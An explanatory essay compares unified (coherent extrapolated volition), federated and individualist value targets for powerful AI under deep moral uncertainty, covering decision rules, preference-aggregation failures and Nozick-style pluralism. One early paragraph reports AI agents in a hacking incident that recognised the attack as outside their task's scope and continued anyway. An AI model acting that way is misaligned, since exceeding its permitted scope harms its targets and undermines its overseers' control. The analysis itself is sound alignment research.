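# Choosing between unified, federated and individualist value targets for powerful AI under deep moral uncertainty

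## The decision and the uncertainty around it

A value target is what the builders of an AI system design it to promote or respect when it acts on its own judgement. It matters where an instruction leaves something open. An instruction to buy a train ticket, for example, may not specify whether the AI may mislead the seller to get a lower price. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished between aligning an AI with instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) treats the choice among such targets as an open normative problem, separate from the problems of finding out what people want and keeping up as their wants change.

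A poor value target does limited damage as long as a person checks each output and can throw it away. With less supervision, more of the result depends on the target. *The Specification Trap* (2025) similarly argues that fixed values fall short for systems of growing capability and autonomy, but that this is no reason to abandon today's training methods for AI that people use as a tool. Großmann cites a recent case that shows the difference. In a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, AI agents described the attack as outside the intended scope of their task and carried on with it.

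Proposals for a value target fall into three broad families. A *unified target* is one set of values, combined from those of many people, that governs everything the AI does. The best-known example is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to build AI around what humankind would want if it knew more and had thought longer.

A *federated target* keeps separate values for separate communities, with common rules for dealings between them. A monastery and an artists' colony could each have AI that serves its own way of life, while the common rules covered trade, pollution and people who want to move. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) takes a similar approach, rejecting Yudkowsky's framing and looking to the norms of particular communities.

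Under an *individualist target*, the AI follows each person's values within that person's own domain or share of resources. It might use one person's share for a nature reserve and a neighbour's for a racetrack.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and normative uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight defined risk in 1921 as uncertainty with known odds. An insurer, for example, cannot tell whose house will burn down this year but has a good idea of how many will. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research institute RAND, uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how probable its possible states are, or how to value the outcomes. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that methods built on prediction can undermine trust and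 hinder good decisions under such conditions.

Normative uncertainty is uncertainty about values rather than facts. In *Governing climate risks in the face of normative uncertainties*, Taebi, Kwakkel and Kermisch (2020) define it as a situation where either several incompatible courses of action can each be partly defended on moral grounds, or no course of action can be fully defended. They divide it into four kinds and acknowledge that these overlap.

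*Evolutionary* normative uncertainty concerns which norms will apply in future, and their main example is Dutch flood protection. After a flood in 1916, the Dutch dammed off the Zuiderzee, then an arm of the sea. The dam made the coast safer, but it destroyed a large estuary and cut fishing villages off from open water. After the flood of 1953 they began closing more estuaries, until discontent over environmental damage and lost livelihoods deadlocked the plan for the Eastern Scheldt. They resolved the deadlock by building a movable barrier, which cost much more than a dam but stays open except when flooding threatens. By the near-floods of 1993 and 1995, the preferred strategy was to give the rivers more room. In under a century, ecology had come to matter at least as much as safety. An AI built around the values of one decade could end up like the first dam, suited to the priorities of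 its time but not to later ones.

Of the other three kinds, *theoretical* normative uncertainty arises where ethical theories disagree, for instance over whether a large total benefit can justify endangering a few people. *Conceptual* uncertainty arises where people rank or interpret the same value differently. For example, self-determination may belong to persons or to peoples, which matters a good deal for the choice between an individualist and a federated target. *Epistemic* uncertainty arises where knowledge of morally important facts is incomplete, or where the same evidence can be interpreted in several ways. Taebi and colleagues doubt that more research will reliably reduce epistemic uncertainty, and note that research can make a controversy worse when the parties differ over values.

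Deep and normative uncertainty are different, though they overlap in RAND's last item, the value of outcomes. Ten people who are each sure of their own values but disagree with one another face deep uncertainty as a group, while a single person torn between two principles faces normative uncertainty. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, connect the two by arguing that doubt about values is the rational response to seeing people disagree about them. They add that disagreement about the standards for settling such disputes should likewise lead to doubt about those standards.

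The choice of a value target involves risk, deep uncertainty and normative uncertainty. How often a system misreads a stated preference is a matter of risk, because engineers can test it thousands of times. How a federation of communities with powerful AI would behave over a century is deeply uncertain, because no such federation has existed and there is no agreed model of one. Whether a community's self-rule matters in itself, or only because its members live better that way, is a normative question that records of past federations could not answer.

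A mistake in this choice may be hard to undo. Rulers have always had trouble keeping their supporters loyal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that AI supporters with permanent values would largely remove that trouble, so a regime or its values could last for an extremely long time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future (roughly, how much possible futures differ in how good they are) to shrink by about a third this century. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover, but is not confident that the events that would cause it will happen.

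The blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* argues that values could become permanent only if an AI improved itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else, and doubts that this would happen. It adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to the word "forever", but it does little to lower the stakes, since a bad target that lasted a few centuries would still be grave.

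### Options, states, scores and credences

The standard way to lay out a choice like this in decision theory is a table with a row for each available act, a column for each way the uncertain matters could turn out, and a consequence in each cell (Helgeson, 2018, *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*).

A medical case from the philosopher Frank Jackson shows how the table works. The numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Drug B will either cure it completely or kill him, and Jill cannot tell which.

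| | Drug B is the cure | Drug B is the killer |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug A** | 90 | 90 |
| **Drug B** | 100 | −100 |

The two drugs are Jill's *options*. The columns are *states*, the ways things might be for all she knows. Each number is a *score* for how good that option is if that state is the true one. Her *credence* in a state is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. She has no evidence either way, so her credence in each state is 0.5.

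One option *dominates* another if it scores at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Neither drug dominates here, because B does better in the left column and A in the right. Suppose the pharmacy also stocks an older version of drug A that gives the same relief but causes a headache, so it scores 80 in both states. Drug A dominates the older version, so Jill can rule the older version out without judging how likely each state is.

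Dominitz and Manski (2025) write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that researchers nearly all agree on that step. They see no single best method for choosing among the remaining options, only reasonable ones, and they quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson's remark that situations with a best rule are "rare and uninteresting".

Jackson's full example includes a third drug, C, which kills if B cures and cures if B kills. Jill therefore knows that drug A is not the best option in either state, but she should still prescribe it. Similarly, a value target that is not the best under any moral view may still be the right one to build.

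The states in a decision table can be moral views, meaning positions on what makes outcomes or actions good. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who has a credence of 0.49 that the animals of some species have moral standing, and who could do a human being a very small favour that would cause those animals massive harm. The facts of the case are clear, so the columns differ only in whether the harm counts morally.

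The philosophers Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden reject this use of the table. They hold that what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles, regardless of how likely people think those principles are to be true. Harman argues that ignorance of morality would otherwise excuse wrongdoing. Their view may be right about blame, but it is of little use as guidance for people who have to build something, much as "prescribe the drug that works" is of little use to Jill. Abelard Podgorski has also argued that a rule that ignores moral beliefs will sometimes recommend an act that is certain to be morally worse than an available alternative.

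Two conditions on the table matter more for value targets than for drugs. First, the chooser has to list the states in advance, so a moral view that nobody has thought of gets no column. Second, the states should not depend on the option chosen. The columns therefore have to represent moral views being correct, not being popular. The choice of option does not affect whether a view is correct, at least if its correctness does not rest on opinion. But it can affect what people believe because, as Großmann points out, AI in wide use may shift the values by which people later judge it.

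### The nearest published work

Much alignment research tries to get round moral disagreement by combining many people's preferences. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern (2026) describes alignment as a pipeline from people's judgements to a learned objective to the system's behaviour. If the people supplying the judgements really disagree, learning from them goes beyond statistical estimation and aggregates their preferences, much as an election does.

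Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's preferences still requires moral commitments, because someone has to decide whose preferences count, how to measure them and which procedure combines them. The choice of procedure alone can change the result. If two friends rate one film 10 and 2 and another 5 and 5, the first wins when the ratings are added (12 to 10), but the second wins when the less happy friend takes priority (5 to 2). *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) makes the same point about AI that recommends things to groups. When two established rules disagree, the ratings alone do not determine the choice, so someone needs the authority to pick the rule. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) offers methods for picking one, but these also depend on a judgement about what makes a rule good.

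Baum and Slavkovik would keep aggregation, but they want its assumptions stated and open to challenge, and they think some decisions belong to individuals. A person who considers nudity wrong, for instance, may want a phone that blocks such images whatever the majority thinks. Their argument applies to all three families. A unified target is not neutral just because it draws on everyone, and federated and individualist targets also involve a moral choice about who has the final say over what. Baum and Slavkovik give one formula for combining rival moral views, which weights each view by its probability, but those probabilities are unavailable under deep uncertainty.

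Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, sorts responses to moral disagreement into three kinds. *Moral solutions* apply a moral theory or principle and largely ignore who believes what. *Compromise solutions*, such as voting, use people's views as input to a fair procedure. *Epistemic solutions* treat those views as evidence about which moral claims are true. For example, some people think seatbelt laws are morally required because seatbelts save lives, while others find the laws repugnant because they infringe freedom. A designer could apply a principle about liberty, hold a vote, or estimate how likely each side is to be right and hedge. People may also disagree about which of these methods is right, and about how to settle that disagreement, so at some point the designer has to choose a method without full agreement or certainty.

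Robinson proposes to choose the starting point by *moral risk*, which combines the chance of making a moral mistake with how much would be lost by making it. An option that every plausible moral theory permits carries little moral risk. Destroying the world to end all suffering carries an enormous moral risk, since it could be the best available act or the worst. Robinson finds that this test does not favour any of the three kinds of solution in general, and leaves open how to identify and weigh the risks. The rules of decision theory might fill this gap, because each specifies how to trade off how badly an option could go wrong under one moral view against how badly it could go wrong under another.

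No published study appears to have applied the full range of these rules to the choice among unified, federated and individualist targets. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) is closely related. It follows the computer scientist Stuart Russell in treating alignment as the choice of a policy under uncertainty about values, but it focuses on evaluating systems already in use. The rules are well established in economics, engineering, climate planning and moral philosophy. However, applying all of them to one table that scores the three targets against moral views is new, so there is no precedent to check it against. The scores in the table are invented to show how the rules work and are not estimates.

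The analysis starts with the rows of the table, describing more closely what each target would have an AI do, and then covers the columns and the scores. The first decision rule to try is expected value, which needs a credence for every moral view. Minimax regret, info-gap analysis and robust decision making can work without a full set of credences. Voting, bargaining and dividing resources among moral views come next, and the last step is to ask how much of the choice anyone has to settle now.

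## Describing the unified target: one set of values for everyone

The unified row of the table covers several designs, which differ in how they turn many people's values into one set. An AI could work out what everyone would agree on after long reflection. It could also hold something like an election, add up how much each outcome is worth to each person, or have everyone's representatives bargain.

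### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without helping him. His *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. To *extrapolate* a volition is to work out, from a model of someone's mind, what that person would want under better conditions.

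Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to everyone now alive. The AI would model each person's mind and ask what that person would want after four changes:

1. They know more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
2. They think faster and better. Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana might see a simple one after another week of thought.
3. They are closer to the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The killing then drops out of his volition.
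4. They have grown up further in one another's company, so the AI has to model how people would influence each other.

People also have a say in which of their desires the AI should count, and the procedure can rewrite itself if they turn out to want that.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would then look for agreement, weighing how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people share them. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, especially when the extrapolation is long or uncertain. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could follow, that would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

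The AI does not intervene where people's volitions disagree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article on the proposal, illustrates this with pizza toppings. People may never agree on the best one, but nearly everyone would want protection from an AI that turned people into paperclips. The AI would therefore provide that protection and let people choose their own toppings. If it found no agreement even about the paperclips, the extrapolation method would be suspect, according to the article. Yudkowsky wants any such failure to be visible and safe, with the AI calling a programmer or shutting down.

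CEV is a starting procedure, and its first output might be a replacement that people would like better. Yudkowsky imagines that the result could be a set of universal background rules, few enough for people to learn, rather than an AI that manages every life in detail. Later in the same essay, he largely moves the rules on strength and blocking out of the starting procedure, because a built-in requirement to compromise could make it hard to reach better rules. That leaves minorities less secure, since those rules stopped a lukewarm majority from overriding a minority.

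Arbital describes CEV as far too difficult a target for the first AI this powerful. CEV would come second, after a more limited AI had carried out a specific task that removed the immediate danger.

### The case for a single target

One argument for a unified target is that it could reduce conflict over who builds the AI. If each group expects its rivals to build an AI that ignores everyone else, each has a reason to race or fight. Yudkowsky says that if terrorists were programming the AI and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake, he would advise them to extrapolate everyone's values, since they would refuse to copy his. He thinks they would give him the same advice. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would want the AI to use the other's figure or one halfway between, but they could agree to have the AI work it out from the evidence.

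A single target could also make coordination easier afterwards, because an AI with one set of values would not need agreements to protect a shared atmosphere or keep a dangerous weapon out of use. Separate communities or owners would have to negotiate and enforce such agreements.

Perhaps the strongest argument for a unified target is that it can provide universal protections. Suppose people could do anything they liked with their own computers, including creating conscious minds and torturing them. A unified target could forbid this everywhere. It could also protect those whose own wishes are a poor guide to their interests. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult human. The baby's parents and everyone else want that for it, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's mind might turn it into something very strange. But a unified target protects only what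 the combined values support. Yudkowsky worries that a selfish 80% of humanity might vote to allow the torture because they would lose nothing by it.

He also argues that a collective system can later hand control to individuals, while a system of separate individual wishes cannot rewrite the rules that separate them. This is a good reason for caution about fixed private domains, but it assumes that the individualist system has no procedure for amendment and that the collective system would give up control.

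There may be a moral truth, or people may converge on shared values even if there is none. If some moral argument would persuade anyone who heard it with an open mind, extrapolating people's values should reveal it. A unified target would then apply it everywhere, whereas a federation might leave some communities living by mistaken values. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that any single argument would persuade everyone, but he expects a good deal of agreement for other reasons. Some disputes rest on factual errors or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would correct. Hatred also tends to cancel out, as when Indians and Pakistanis hate each other, while goodwill towards everyone, like Gandhi's, adds up.

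Nobody has run such an extrapolation, so this remains a conjecture. Hostilities cancel best when enemies are evenly matched. If many groups dislike the same small group, their hostility adds up too.

### Majority voting

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg (2025) tests unified designs by assuming that all the engineering works, so the AI understands every person perfectly and does exactly what its design requires. Any remaining harm must then come from the target.

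One of the tests concerns the *Condorcet criterion* from voting theory, which requires a rule to choose any option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. Suppose that 51% of people agree about everything and would find it mildly pleasant for the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That option would beat every alternative by 51% to 49%, so an AI that follows the criterion would carry it out. The majority barely cares and the minority cares enormously, but one-on-one votes do not measure strength of feeling. Letting the AI choose lotteries over outcomes does not help, since the majority would prefer a lottery that makes this outcome certain.

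Elections between human politicians rarely lead to persecution of a minority, even where the voting rule would allow it. Persecution also harms the majority, sometimes to the point of civil war, and a mild preference is not worth that harm. A sufficiently powerful AI could make it possible to persecute the minority without harming the majority.

Real majorities do not agree about everything, but the argument only requires them to agree on a first choice, because an option that 51% of people rank first will win however they rank the rest. Even so, an AI could choose among an immense number of possible futures, and it would take remarkable agreement for half of humanity to rank the same one first. Cederborg mentions that this could happen if many people value having the same values as the majority.

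### Adding up utilities

A sum can reflect how strongly people feel. If persecuting a minority gives 1 point to each of 51 people and takes 50 points from each of the other 49, the total falls by 2,399, so the AI leaves the minority alone.

It is hard to define a point. Economists describe a person's preferences with a *utility function*, which gives each option a number. The preferences determine how the gaps between one person's numbers compare, but they do not fix the unit. Multiplying all of Alice's numbers by a thousand describes the same preferences, yet it would let her decide almost everything. Somebody therefore has to normalise the functions, which means putting them on a common scale.

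Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare several ways of doing this. Their main interest is in comparing moral theories, but they believe their arguments also bear on comparisons between people. They look for the method that best gives everyone an "equal say" and tentatively favour *variance normalisation*. The variance of a person's utilities is the average squared distance of each option's utility from that person's mean. If person *i* gives option *x* the utility *u*ᵢ(*x*), with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the scaled utility is

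*v*ᵢ(*x*) = (*u*ᵢ(*x*) − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

Everyone's scaled utilities now have a variance of 1, and the AI chooses the option with the largest total scaled utility. If a person is indifferent between all the options, their variance is zero and can't be used as a divisor, so the method leaves their utilities unchanged. One reason for such scaling is to limit the influence of a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that they would outweigh everyone else's.

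Cederborg describes someone, Bob, who can still outweigh everyone else. Bob gives one option the highest possible utility and all the others the lowest. Say these utilities are 1 and 0, and that there are *N* options with equal weight. Bob's mean is then 1/*N* and his variance is (1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*). Dividing his utilities by the square root of this variance widens the gap between his one good option and the rest from 1 to *N*/√(*N* − 1), which is about √*N* when *N* is large.

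For an ordinary person, by contrast, half the options are close to the best and half are close to the worst. With utilities of 1 and 0, the variance is 1/4 and the scaled gap is 2, however many options there are. Bob's favourite therefore wins whenever √*N* is more than twice the number of ordinary people, even if it is the worst possible outcome for all of them.

| Number of options | Bob's gap | Ordinary people he can outvote |
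|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 50 |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | about 500,000 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | about 8 billion |

It takes only 68 independent yes-or-no choices to produce more combinations than the last number. Cederborg argues that the options include every successor AI that the first one might build. Bob cares only about getting the exact successor he wants as soon as possible, while other people would be almost as happy with any of a huge number of designs. The threshold rises if ordinary people's preferences are less evenly divided, because 2 is the smallest gap a person can have under this method. If their gap were 20, Bob would need a hundred times as many options, which takes only seven more yes-or-no choices.

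There may be nobody quite like Bob among 8 billion people, but the same arithmetic gives extra weight to anyone who is hard to please. A person who is content with one option in a million and equally unhappy with the rest has a gap of about 1,000, and so counts as much as 500 ordinary people. This is less worrying when someone dreads one option in a million, because having the same extra weight against it could protect them from some rare form of persecution.

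Other methods of scaling also have faults. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider two that use average absolute distances instead of squared ones, and Cederborg notes that Bob wins under these as well. He needs fewer options to win, a few tens of billions, because his gap grows in proportion to *N*. *Range normalisation* sets everyone's best option at 1 and worst at 0, so Bob counts for no more than anyone else. But someone who dreads one outcome far more than any other uses most of the scale on it and has little influence over the choice among the rest.

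Another possible repair is to give less weight to options that barely differ. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord weight each option by how likely the decision-maker initially thought it was to come up. The more weight Bob's option has, the less power he gets. But someone would still have to choose the weights for all of humanity, and people start from different beliefs.

Any system that relies on what people report is also vulnerable to dishonesty. An ordinary person could copy Bob's answers and gain his influence. Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that no normalisation can rule out profitable lying unless it makes one person a dictator or allows outcomes that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. Nor can any normalisation prevent irrelevant options from affecting the result without one of these two flaws. This matters because adding trillions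 of futures that nobody wants increases Bob's power.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that a utility function can capture even one person's values. People construct their preferences from reasons and values that may not fit on a single scale, and the preferences change with time and context. They would align many AI systems, each with standards that the people concerned have agreed for its role, instead of aligning one powerful AI with the preferences of humanity as a whole. Bob would then have much less to take over. But agreement among people with different values depends on what happens if they fail to agree, which is the weak point of the best-known bargaining version of CEV.

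### A parliament of everyone

In the parliamentary version of CEV, each person has a delegate who represents their extrapolated wishes, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI will do. Arbital takes the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed a parliament for weighing moral theories. Delegates can use their limited influence on the issues that matter most to them. For example, a small group that cares intensely about animals could prevent cruelty that most other people care little about.

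The majority has a reason to listen because delegates bargain as if a lottery would pick one of them at random to decide everything if talks failed. This expectation is called the *random-dictator baseline*, though the parliament does not actually hold the lottery. The 51% majority in the voting example would no longer be sure of winning. Its members would face a 49% chance of a dictator from the minority, so they would gladly give up a mild wish to persecute in return for better terms.

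Unfortunately, the same rule gives bargaining power to people who want to harm others, and gives the most to those who want to do the most harm. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a tiny number of fanatics who sincerely want the AI to punish all heretics as severely as possible. A powerful AI could inflict almost unlimited suffering, so the heretics' delegates agree to a lesser punishment to avoid even a small chance of a fanatic dictator. The lesser punishment may itself be dreadful, as long as the AI could devise something much worse.

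A calculation by Yudkowsky makes the scale of the problem clear. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Let an empty future be worth 0 to the other 99%, heaven 1 and hell −100. Even if every other dictator would create heaven for all, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to an ordinary person. That is worse than nothing, so the malicious 1% can demand the entire future in exchange for not creating hell. If they were only one person in a thousand, the lottery would be worth 0.899, and the others would still give up about a tenth of the value of the future to be safe.

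Perfect knowledge of everyone's mind would not remove these people's power, because it comes from really wanting the harm, not from bluffing.

In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts the objection and calls it more than sufficient reason to abandon the random-dictator baseline. He adds that anyone who cannot reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, is not smart enough to implement CEV, and that CEV was probably never a good project for humans of ordinary intelligence. Abandoning the baseline removes the rule that gave minorities their bargaining power, and he does not say what should replace it.

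### Possible repairs

Dropping the lottery would again let a solid majority do as it likes. Another proposal keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for *Pareto improvements*, changes that make nobody worse off, so the fanatics could no longer threaten anyone. But Cederborg points out that among billions of people, anything an AI might do, including nothing, makes things worse for somebody, so delegates would have no permitted options.

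Cederborg suggests filtering the preferences before the bargaining starts. The AI would ignore any preference about Steve unless it expresses concern for his well-being or he approves of the AI considering it. This would exclude the fanatics' wish to see him suffer. More generally, Cederborg argues that everyone needs meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts, because a very capable AI that wanted to hurt Steve would find ways around most other safeguards.

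Cederborg illustrates the point with Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else would prefer the AI to change him, and nobody has principles about autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants changes Dave, while an AI that gives him influence over such preferences leaves him alone. Cederborg concludes that protecting individuals in this way is incompatible with doing what a group wants. This conclusion doesn't rule out a unified target, because one set of values can govern everything an AI does and still include a rule that protects Dave.

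That rule would be hard to write, because it would have to specify where Steve's own affairs end and when concern for him is genuine. A preference that everyone live under one religious law is also a preference about Steve, and so is a wish that he not drive drunk. Some fanatics may believe that punishment is good for his soul.

Yudkowsky refuses on principle to write such protections into CEV at the start. He expects its successor to have a bill of rights, but says that if he wrote down ten rights himself, at least three would be wrong. Leaving them out is also risky because, as in the case of the selfish 80%, the people who need the rights may not have the votes to obtain them.

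He considers one final check, a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The job would be difficult because a good future could horrify a judge from the present, just as much of what is better about the America of 2000 would horrify an American from 1800.

Arbital describes a more elaborate check. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone and, separately, those of the people who helped build it. It uses the contributors' extrapolated wishes to accept or reject the general result, but not to edit it. If the result is rejected, the AI tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would have no concern for others if given unchecked power. It checks the new version the same way and shuts down if that is rejected too. This would probably exclude Cederborg's fanatics. But it gives a small, unrepresentative group a veto over everyone else's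 future, and the protection is only as good as that group's values.

### Whose values count

All these methods must specify whose values count. Arbital would use the values of all living humans, including young children and tribes that have never heard of AI. It leaves out other animals, the dead, and any intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe.

It gives three main reasons for leaving out other mammals. People might be wrong to think that animals matter morally, and if they are right, their extrapolated volitions will protect animals anyway. The extrapolated wishes of animals might also be so strange that people would regret giving them power. Finally, including only living humans is a simple rule, and it covers everyone who could oppose the project.

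Arbital acknowledges that the first two reasons could also justify excluding everyone except the builders. The builders could say that they might be wrong to include other people, that they will protect other people anyway if that is right, and that other people might have horrible wishes. The argument therefore rests mainly on the third reason, preventing conflict. But that aim does not clearly justify counting everyone equally. One comment below the article points out that equal weights would drastically reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are among those best placed to obstruct the project. Weighting people by their power might therefore prevent more conflict.

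Bargaining power also can't explain why babies and isolated tribes are on the list. Arbital includes them partly because ignoring powerless living people would be an unpleasant thing to do. That is a moral judgement, and advocates of including all sentient beings ask why it should stop at humans. They compare a list of only humans to a list of only men, or only the head of the company that built the AI. Those left out might do well, but only as far as those on the list cared about them. Factory farming suggests that humans can care very little about animals, although extrapolated humans might care more than present ones.

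The stakes may be even higher for digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers, if such minds are possible. They could be easy to copy in vast numbers, and it might be hard to tell whether they were suffering. Neglecting them could lead to far more suffering than biological animals have ever endured. But including them could also be dangerous. If the AI had to satisfy all the minds that would exist after it acted, it could create trillions with simple wishes and let them outvote everyone else. A safer rule would count new minds only once they existed, and let those already counted decide whether to create them.

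Supporters of a wider list answer the worry about strange wishes by saying that a predator's wish to hunt would count, but so would its prey's much stronger wish not to suffer. This assumes that the AI weighs strength of feeling correctly, and Bob and the fanatics are problem cases for that assumption.

It may be easier to widen the list later than to narrow it. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, whereas beings already on the list would presumably vote against their own removal. This is a reason to start with humans, but only if they would add other beings when they should. If they would not, animals and digital minds would have no vote to correct the mistake. Even so, people who want a wider list may have practical reasons not to insist on one. Most people would probably oppose giving animals equal weight today, and a backlash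 could leave animals worse off than they would be under a humans-only list with strong protections for other species.

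## Describing the federated and individualist targets: values set by communities or by persons

Most of the trouble with unified targets comes from having to combine everyone's values. Federated and individualist targets leave more of those values separate. In a federation, for example, nobody has to work out what a monastery and an artists' colony jointly want, except where they affect each other. A builder describing either kind of target has to specify who sets the values, what domain those values govern, which rules everyone shares, and who enforces those rules.

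### Nozick's framework for utopia

The main model for these targets comes from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. He thought that people differ too much for one kind of society to suit them all. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he also thought that even if there were an ideal society, human relationships are too complex for anyone to design it. He therefore proposed a framework in which people form whatever communities they like. Some of these could be highly illiberal, as *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* explains. A minimal state would stop communities from attacking each other and protect everyone's right to leave.

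The members of a community do not necessarily set its values. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick denies that people have a general right to a say in decisions that affect them. If four men propose to a woman, her answer matters a great deal to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Similarly, if someone founds a private town on rightfully acquired land, the people who move there are protected mainly by their freedom to leave, and they have no right to a say in running the town unless the founder's rules give them one.

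The minimal state has no elections or legislature either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* compares it to a business with directors, shareholders and clients, but one with a monopoly, so competition cannot keep its prices down or its quality up. Nozick does not mention any constitutional limits that might do so instead.

The blog post *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) describes Nozick's three types of utopian. *Imperialistic* utopians would force everyone into their own kind of community, *missionary* utopians would persuade people to join, and *existential* utopians only want their community to exist. Nozick's framework suits everyone except the imperialists. But someone who wants to abolish slavery everywhere is also trying to impose a pattern on communities that reject it, so calling a demand imperialistic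 does not show that it is wrong.

### Polycentric alignment

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) want AI to be governed by a polycentric system, one with many centres of authority. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would come to agree. They compare it to the parallel axiom in geometry. Geometry can be consistent without that axiom, and the flat-plane geometry that relies on it doesn't work on a sphere.

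They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of society as a patchwork quilt. The patches are communities that go on disagreeing, and the stitches are courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise. People do not have to like a rule for it to work. They may accept a judge's ruling because the procedure was fair, or obey because the state forces them to, as when the American government enforced desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*. They may also comply out of self-interest or habit.

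Leibo and colleagues argue that deep disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. This is a good reason not to wait for agreement before building institutions. It is weaker evidence against coherent extrapolated volition, which depends on what people would want after changes far greater than any researchers have observed.

They propose four design principles. AI should have information about the setting it works in, communities should shape the norms of the AI they use, the AI should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval, and authority should be spread among users, developers, platforms and regulators. For example, a comedy-writing assistant could make a mildly offensive joke that would be unacceptable from a technical support assistant, even if both ran on the same model. The company that trained the model would maintain basic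 safety rules for both.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) adopts these principles and describes institutions that could carry them out. A profession or local community could form a cooperative to write down its values and turn them into an add-on for a general model. Members who disagreed could copy the add-on and change it, or leave. A parent could buy a home-schooling package from an educational charity, and an online forum could decide how strict its AI should be. Auditors would test whether a model upheld its intended values, arbitrators would settle disputes between AI agents, and standards bodies would write the protocols for how agents deal with each other.

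Laukkonen and colleagues think that safety rules might work under some central control, but that any central definition of the good life would lead to paternalism or authoritarianism, because knowledge of what makes lives go well is scattered and local. Sharing safety rules while letting ideas of the good life differ is therefore attractive, but people also disagree about what counts as a matter of safety. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest some values that many cultures share, such as bodily safety and the ability to form relationships, but acknowledge that some traditions rank these below collective stability or ideological purity. They settle on values that at least leave room for liberty and pluralism, though these would still impose other people's values on a community that rejects pluralism.

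*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) argues that alignment lets a few companies decide which views their models reproduce, and that consulting the public changes little. In one project, about 1,000 Americans helped to write principles for a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that the public's principles overlapped little with its own, but adopted only one of them in its later models. A target is federated only if communities can decide what their AI does, rather than just advise a company that still sets the values.

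### Personalised chatbots and AI that could reshape the world

Most of these proposals are about language models like today's. Choosing a chatbot's values is a much smaller decision than choosing a value target for an AI that could reshape the world. Peter and Devlin's two examples are a chatbot that advises voters and a character in a video game. If either has poor values, people can stop using it and still have the same laws, courts and property. A very powerful AI might run the courts, allocate the land and control the energy supply, so its target would have to cover what institutions now provide.

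Leaving would also be harder than it is for dissatisfied users of an open model, who can copy the model and change their copy, because a group that falls out with its neighbours can't duplicate the river valley they share.

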